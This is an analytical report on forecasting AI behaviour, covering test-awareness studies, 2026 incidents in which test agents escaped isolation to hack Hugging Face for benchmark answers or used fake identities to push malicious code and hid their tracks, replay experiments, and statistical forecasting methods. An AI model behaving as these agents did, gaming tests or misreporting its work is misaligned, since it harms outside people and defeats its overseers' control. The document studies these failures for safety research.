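A model that behaves better when it suspects a test may be acting strategically, because it expects good behaviour to earn approval or keep its developers from changing it. Or it may have a learned response to test-like prompts. Much alignment training rewards careful behaviour in artificial scenarios, so a model could learn to be careful whenever a prompt looks artificial, without expecting to gain anything by it.

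The learned response is the simpler explanation, and there is evidence that it could be enough. Heidari and colleagues found that two models already distinguished test prompts from real conversations before any training as assistants, and that the distinction became clearer after the first stage of that training. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to study unspoken awareness of tests. Its output contains a marker that responds to signs of a test. The marker became more common with a line stating that the scenario was an evaluation, and nearly disappeared with a line stating that it wasn't. So a model could change its behaviour when someone mentions a test without having a hidden plan.

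Hsu and Arnesen's results may not be further evidence against strategy. A model trying to impress its testers should normally do better in tests, but it can misunderstand what a test is for, and would then do worse the harder it tried.

A better experiment changes what the model expects to gain while keeping the prompt the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, before any safety training. They trained two copies further on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. The documents for the first copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and those for the second described one that rewards honesty. Both copies then faced the same coding task, in which they could keep a promise to a supervisor or break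 it to finish the work. The first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With a version of o3 from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A fixed response to the prompt's wording can't explain this difference, because the wording was the same. The copies acted on what they had learned about the grader, and continued training made them more sensitive to it. This is good evidence of strategy in a limited sense, but it doesn't show that o3 was hiding some other goal. As Højmark and colleagues say, their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect something else.

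OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes another experiment, a quiz in which the model knew that it was being tested. In one version, a high score would stop its developers from releasing it, while in the other a low score would. During o3's training, reasoning about the test became more common only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. If the model had just been responding to the word "test", this reasoning should have become more common in both versions. However, penalising high scores is also stranger than penalising low ones, which could have prompted some of the extra reasoning.

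A model's written reasoning may not settle the question either. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of this stage of training and release, the share of runs in which o3 falsified the log or took a similar misaligned action fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The share in which it reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or not to write such reasoning down.

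How long a forecast of a model's behaviour stays accurate would depend on whether the model's reaction to tests is a learned response or a strategy. If it is a learned response, testers can find out which features of a prompt trigger it and correct their forecasts, and the correction should hold until someone retrains the model. If it is a strategy, the model may respond to what it learns about the testers' methods, like Scriven's avoider, and a correction that works at first may fail once those methods are public.

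### What strategic opacity requires

An agent needs goals to have a reason to avoid prediction, and it needs some model of the observer to know what would make it predictable. Pluribus had the goal of winning chips, and it took account of what opponents could infer from its bets. A casino's dice have no goal and no model of the observer. They are unpredictable because the casino wants to avoid the losses it would suffer if gamblers could foresee the numbers. An AI model with only a learned response to test-like prompts doesn't need a model of the observer either. It misleads testers as Turing's program defeated its observers, by following a rule they don't know.

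A system can have goals and a model of an observer without being sentient. Pluribus could balance its bluffs without enjoying a win or fearing a loss, because its method needs only the rules, the payoffs and a great deal of calculation. Hinton takes models' reactions to tests as a sign of consciousness, but a learned response or a strategy like Pluribus's would produce the same reactions.

Strategic opacity doesn't require indeterminism either. In the matching game, a pseudo-random number generator protects the opponent just as well as real chance would, provided that the matcher doesn't know its starting value. A deterministic model can also behave differently when its input contains signs of a test. It can react to an observer only through its input, so an exact rerun gives the same behaviour whether or not anyone is watching. But a test written in advance will seldom exactly match the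 input the model later receives in use, and any difference might be the clue it responds to.

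## Two July 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. In July 2026, however, AI agents misbehaved during tests, attacking companies and people who had no part in the testing. Nobody had asked them to do this, and headlines said they had gone "rogue".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, could exploit known software weaknesses. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to see everything the models could do. OpenAI had meant the test environment to be isolated, but the agent found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models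 and datasets, to get the benchmark's hidden answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Jungco mentions in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that the agent had also accessed four other public services during the same test. The damage disclosed at the time was limited. The agent had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, and Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to its public models.

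Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had cheated to do its task and had not gone rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means only that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He doesn't suggest that the agent had developed malicious goals of its own, but he says hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

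Training can produce behaviour that no developer wanted, even in an agent without free will, as with the shop's agent that buys 4,000 umbrellas because its developers rewarded low prices. OpenAI designed a test and trained models to do well at tasks, but it did not design a break-in. The National's editorial denying that AI has free will therefore goes too far when it describes the hack as an example of systems behaving exactly as people had designed them to.

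### What people could have foreseen

People had good reason to predict, in broad terms, that an agent would cheat if it could reach the answers. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had decrypted the answers to a web-search test. OODA Loop's *What Happened* recounts that OpenAI models in training had created a message board where they shared ways to hack and cheat, though they were not taking a security test at the time. Anyone who had read that board was better placed than the public to forecast the break-in.

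The target was harder to foresee, though it was not arbitrary. Someone who assumed that the agent would look for the answers could have made a fairly short list of companies that might hold them. But few people would have made such a list for an agent they believed was cut off from the internet. A novice can be sure that a chess program won't knock over the board, and OpenAI had tried to limit its agent's actions in a similar way. Those limits failed, which invalidated any forecast that relied on them.

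The attack's scale surprised even specialists. Woodward saw no wholly new hacking method in it, but he was struck by how the agent combined several weaknesses and kept going into a live system. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said that companies had run tests like this for years but the models had become more capable. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the incident the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. So the earlier public record gave a base rate of zero for these attacks, but that record came mostly from weaker models.

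### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI found a second case on 28 July. It had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Unlike in OpenAI's test, no agent had to escape from anything.

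In the most serious run, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

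Accounts of the incident give different numbers because some count actions and others count runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions, while Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The figures are consistent:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Separate actions |
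|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

The number of runs better indicates how often this happens than the number of actions. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so that total better reflects how far one run went.

### What nine runs out of 43 can show

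If UK AISI repeated the 43 runs under the same conditions, chance would probably give a slightly different count, so the underlying rate could be somewhat above or below 21%. One standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every rate p that could plausibly have produced the observed share of 0.209:

|0.209 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 43)

The square root is the typical chance variation in a share of 43 runs, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The lowest rate that satisfies the condition is about 0.114 and the highest is about 0.352, so the 95% interval is roughly 11% to 35%. At 0.114, the square root is 0.0485, and 1.96 times that is 0.095, which is the difference between 0.114 and 0.209.

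The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but some of these were not. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent in one run published its account's login details so that other agents taking the test could use them. It later left instructions for working together, and UK AISI says later agents found and used what it had left. Misconduct in one run could therefore make misconduct in another more likely, so the interval is too narrow.

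The 21% also applies only to this set-up and doesn't show how often Mythos 5 attacks people in ordinary use. The 43 runs used two simulated networks, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. UK AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some runs went wrong even though the agent had the instructions it needed. UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. In a separate review after four other break-ins by its models, Anthropic had Claude examine 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found no further cases as serious as those four.

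UK AISI admits it did not expect agents to use the internet against real people. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because alignment training had seemed to make this unnecessary.

Anthropic describes an earlier case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Someone who knew of that case could have foreseen that an agent might pressure a maintainer, but the fake identities and malicious code went well beyond what happened in that case.

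### Replaying the attack

The agent reasoned inconsistently during the original run. iTnews reports that it concluded that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it treated the developers there as part of the test. To find out whether better information would have stopped it, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code.

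The researchers edited a summary that Mythos 5 had written of its own work. When an agent's record of a long task gets too long, the software has the model write a summary and continue from that. Mythos 5's summary described the developers with words such as "persona", so the researchers first replaced these with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that a developer's account was older than the exercise, that the developers were not authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. They tested ten models with nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to 16, and ran 25 replays of each combination. Another AI model simulated the results of the agents' actions, and nothing reached the internet.

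The researchers also gave models the same summaries and asked them directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. Starting at about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with instructions to leave the developers alone and undo what the agent had already done. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

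"Continued" here includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. Real instructions about scope would usually come from the user or the developer, and a model might take those more seriously than a line in its own summary. Even so, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person changed what it said when asked but had no visible effect on what it did, while a direct order stopped it most of the time.

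Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap.

Asking a model directly about harm prompts it to consider harm, which it may not do in the middle of a task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do twenty hours into a hard task.

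### The same behaviour in a hundred other scenarios

To test whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also invented 100 security challenges. The agent started each challenge with a summary of many failed attempts to solve it. The researchers recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
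|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters for forecasting. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to attack, and a more skilled model with the same priorities might find one. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because it ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

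Mythos 5's behaviour varied widely with its situation. It took unsanctioned actions in 21% of the original runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the invented scenarios. It continued the attack in every replay with 16 clarifications, but in only 12% of replays with the added order. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but no single number could describe how likely Mythos 5 is to attack somebody.

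Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attacked in the invented scenarios, where the agent had to think of an attack and start it. But all three often continued the attack in the replays, which began with one already under way. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model may carry on with a plan it would rarely have begun. If so, a forecaster needs to know what is already in an agent's summary as well as which model is given it.

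### How the institute and Anthropic explain it

UK AISI says that the agent was trying to complete its task. It was persistent, its objective was difficult, and some of the routes it found involved deceiving people, though nobody had instructed it to do so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses this case together with separate break-ins by Claude models, and blames a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. One is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The other is motivated reasoning, in which a model's reasoning favours conclusions that let it carry on. Anthropic had described both general tendencies before the incidents, in documents published with earlier models.

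Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and found a good deal of evidence for motivated reasoning in its answers. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17%, it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes that the exercise called for the attack.

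Simple incompetence, which would be a less worrying explanation, doesn't fit the results well. Every invalid argument the researchers recorded favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite view. Mythos 5 also made more of these invalid arguments than Anthropic models that are less capable overall.

The bias also grew during the attack. In the 25 replays with 16 clarifications, the longer Mythos 5 had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't easily explain this. The researchers had another model assess what the agent had learned during the attack. It judged that the evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 replays, and towards a link in one.

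The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favoured those that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish. They call their evidence indirect because they don't know the details of how Anthropic trained the model. Alignment training may also have taught Mythos 5 to answer questions about harm correctly but carried over less well to long tasks.

### Why later models behaved better

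Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether its successors attacked less because of training or because they recognised the tests. Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently credit training. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the invented scenarios, and the later Anthropic models did so far more often. Anthropic apparently gives training more of the credit.

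The reasons in the table are some evidence for Anthropic's view, since the later models mostly said that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. But a model that has recognised an alignment test might write the same thing. Looking only at runs in which a model never mentions a test would not rule this out, because work with probes has shown that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use without saying so. The dispute matters because an improvement due to training should carry over to real use, while one due to recognising tests may not.

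By contrast, the share of scenarios in which OpenAI's models tried to deliver malicious code rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real. But its instructions did not permit the attacks. The researchers also point out that models have wrongly called real people simulated, so a claim that everything is fake is a weak excuse.

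### What free will would add

Mythos 5 has a reasonable claim to free will under List's conditions, because it pursued a goal, had other courses of action, and usually behaved differently when its summary contained an order to stop. In the replays with 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 without the order and in only three with it. The order explains this difference, and free will can't, because Mythos 5 had free will in both sets of replays if it has free will at all.

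The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays, but by List's standard it presumably has as much free will as Mythos 5, so free will can't explain why Mythos 5 attacked and Opus 5.5 did not. Training could explain it, and so could a difference in how readily the two models recognise tests.

The three replays differed from the other 22 even though all 25 began with the same summary. The software chose the agent's words partly at random, and the simulated responses could also vary. Either would produce some variation even in an agent without free will.

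Treating Mythos 5 as an agent with goals helps predict what it will do, as long as the forecaster picks the right goal. A forecaster who believed its answers and assumed that it would avoid harming real people would have expected it to stop once it had all 16 clarifications, and would have been wrong every time. The prediction that it would keep working on its task unless told to stop would have been right in all 25 replays without an order to stop and in 22 of the 25 with one.

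## Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

The Mythos 5 replays came after the incident, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to forecast its behaviour before anyone has used it.

### From small training runs to a large one

Large training runs cost too much to repeat, so developers use cheap ones to estimate what an expensive one will produce. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success with the model that later ran Voyager. The company forecast GPT-4's final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a power law to their losses:

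L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as C grows. Suppose c is 1, b is −0.1, and a run with one ten-thousandth of the full computing power has a loss of 3.51. The part of the loss above c is 2.51, and each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies that part by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. After four such increases it is about 1.00, so the forecast loss for the full run is about 2.00.

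OpenAI's small models each used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The company made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was very accurate.

A good forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict its particular abilities, because loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on adding long numbers. If training raises the probability the model assigns to those tokens from 1% to 99%, the loss on them falls by ln 99, or about 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.000046, which is too small to notice on the loss curve even though the model has learned to add.

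OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Extrapolation would have failed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, because earlier models had done worse at it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better.

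Performance on single tasks has remained difficult to forecast. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports that average accuracy over many tasks was predictable, but that forecasts for individual tasks were much noisier. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that work and found that accuracy improved smoothly with falling loss on only 18. On the others, accuracy got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied noisily or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on the experimental set-up. A test of common sense showed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, where the questions had fewer answer choices.

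Better methods have since reduced the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to extrapolate from the records of many public models. Its forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. However, the network needs a record of how accuracy has changed so far, so it is more useful during a training run than before one.

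### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. This worried safety researchers, since a dangerous ability might appear just as unpredictably.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, its accuracy is roughly p^L. For answers of ten tokens:

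| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column improves steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested small GPT-3 models on more arithmetic problems, even these scored better than chance.

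The jumps still matter, because someone who needs a correct ten-digit sum has little use for eight correct digits. But this explanation makes them easier to forecast. A developer who sees the chance of getting each token right rising steadily through 80% can estimate when whole answers will start to be correct.

Some sudden gains in ability still appear when the scoring rule changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained models of each size hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters: models that could add the longer numbers and models that couldn't. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous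 measure of error.

Larger models were more likely to succeed, and this likelihood mostly rose gradually. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump from failure to success, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck. The right forecast for the next model is therefore a probability, as it is for rain. Weather forecasters can estimate the chance of rain by running dozens of simulations, but a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once.

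Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in when abilities appear. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. In a task that required copying a repeated pattern, some of the smaller models never succeeded. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but at different points in training. The probability of the right token jumped when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared early.

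The dispute has therefore narrowed but not ended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that scoring rules explain some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

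Measurements inside a model may give some warning of a new ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks a precursor of pattern copying inside models during training. In four of five public sets of models, the precursor gave an earlier warning than the best possible alarm based on loss, and it never appeared after the ability did. One model had the precursor but not the ability after 1 billion tokens of training, and had the ability by 21 billion. But some of the predictions registered in advance failed. The approach also requires knowing which precursor to look for, and nobody has a list of precursors for the abilities that worry people most.

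Language models are not yet much help in forecasting training. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), no forecaster shown a single run consistently did better than assuming the run's score would stay the same. When a run had stalled, the models predicted gains that did not happen.

### Behaviour too rare to show up in a test

Testing may not reveal what a finished model will occasionally do, even if the developer knows what it can do. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every million queries on average. The chance of seeing this in 10,000 tests is about 1%. If users send a billion queries after release, the developer should expect it to happen about 1,000 times.

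UK AISI could estimate a rate because it saw nine bad runs out of 43. A developer who sees no bad runs in n tests can only set an upper limit on the rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is about 3/n, because a behaviour with that rate would be absent from all n tests only about 5% of the time.

| Tests | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour | Upper limit if nothing happens | Occurrences this limit allows in a billion queries |
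|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behaviour. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, that probability is 0.1%. An ordinary test would probably record a refusal and count the request as safe. For a specific harmful sentence, they multiply the probabilities the model gives to each token in it. This lets them measure chances far below one in a million without sampling any answers.

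The highest of these probabilities matter most, because a few unusually effective queries often carry much of the risk. The method estimates how high they will go when there are many more queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and find what share of the queries scored at least that high.
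3. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would reach, where n is the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and one of those, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this plot. It implies that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. If that factor is one half, the figures might be:

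| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But 100,000 queries would probably include one that produced the unwanted behaviour about one in every ten times it was tried.

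To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of various dangerous substances. They used small sets of requests to forecast the results for large ones, mostly measuring the probability that a model would output one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the set sizes and models they tried. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the danger 72% of the time, while theirs did so 34% of the time.

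A factor of ten is a wide margin of error. If the forecast failure rate is one in 1,000, the true rate could easily be one in 100. But such a forecast is still useful when the alternative is a test with no failures, which can't distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion.

The forecasts also depend on strong assumptions. The test queries must come from the same distribution as the real ones, and the ten highest scores must already lie on the straight part of the curve. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. A forecast from 1,000 tests to a billion queries extrapolates by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the curve stays straight that far.

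A newer method estimates how often a model behaves in a rare way by making that behaviour more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal calculations to create an unsafe version, then correcting the estimate for the change, a technique called importance sampling. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 100,000 times as likely from it as from the original, then the original gives harmful answers one time in a million. A few hundred samples may be enough to estimate that rate. Each estimate applies to a given query, so the developer still has to know which queries people will send.

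### Which tasks a model will fail

A company that wants to use a model for a particular job needs to know whether the model will succeed at it. An average test score doesn't tell them that. If a model solves 80% of the problems in a mathematics test, a forecast based only on that average gives it an 80% chance of solving each problem, however easy or hard.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science each question demands. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. They then ran 15 models on the questions and measured each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a question demands level 4 reasoning and a model's ability is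 only 2, the model will probably fail, and the gap between the two levels explains why.

To make their forecasts, they trained a simple statistical program on these ratings. They judged it by how often the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average success rate for every question.

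| Questions being forecast | Program using the 18 scales | Language model trained on the questions' text |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The program also used a rating of how hard each answer is to guess. The program's advantage grew as the questions became less familiar, which is when a forecast is most useful. Its probabilities were well calibrated, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. But none of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, and forecasts worsened more on new benchmarks for models that reasoned before answering than for the others. The score for forecasts of OpenAI's o1, for example, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of questions hard enough for strong models. If they are right, forecasters will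 need harder questions as models improve.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can take test questions from that model's real conversations, which are a better source than any benchmark. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes a real conversation, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write one. AI graders then count how often the new replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI repeats the counts on the new model's real conversations and compares them with the forecast.

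The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The method correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The replays also looked realistic to a model asked to pick out tests. It flagged about 5% of them, the same share as for real conversations, but at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

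However, for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, but less accurate for most of the other kinds. So replaying conversations is most useful when the rates are about to change substantially, which a developer doesn't know beforehand.

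The largest forecasting error was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between their test environment and the real one. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the test replies with different software from the kind that serves real users, a problem they have since corrected. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the test environment had matched the real one exactly.

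Giving agents realistic tools is harder, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a simulated run with a real one mistook the simulation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model a copy of the code and records of past tool use, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

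Outsiders can rarely run such tests because, as OpenAI points out, companies usually cannot share private conversations. The researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to check roughly which kinds of misbehaviour are common.

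### Asking the model

Asking a model what it will do would take much less work. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that behaviour. One interpretation is that a model has privileged access to its own workings. Another group of researchers replied that models predict any similar model well, and that each model is most similar to itself.

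Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested models without special training on nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving in when a user pushes back. They measured the correlation between each model's predictions and its actual rates of these behaviours, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Question put to the model | Correlation with its behaviour |
|---|---|
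| How would you behave? | 0.04 |
| How would you behave on these exact test items? | 0.24 |
| How would capable AI agents in general behave on them? | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. This suggests that the models were drawing on general knowledge of AI systems. Larger models showed no clear gain in self-knowledge. Questions about "you" also produced more flattering answers, which understated harmful behaviour. Mythos 5 also behaved worse than its answer implied when it told researchers that an attack would be harmful and then carried on with it.

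Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed that behaviour. The forecaster then has the problem MacKay described, in which a correct description of someone goes out of date once they believe it.

### What breaks these forecasts

All these methods rely on the future resembling the sample. The simplest way this can fail is that the setting is new. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable based on earlier, weaker models, but that judgment did not hold for Mythos 5. Even without a new model, usage changes with the seasons, the news and the products companies build. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

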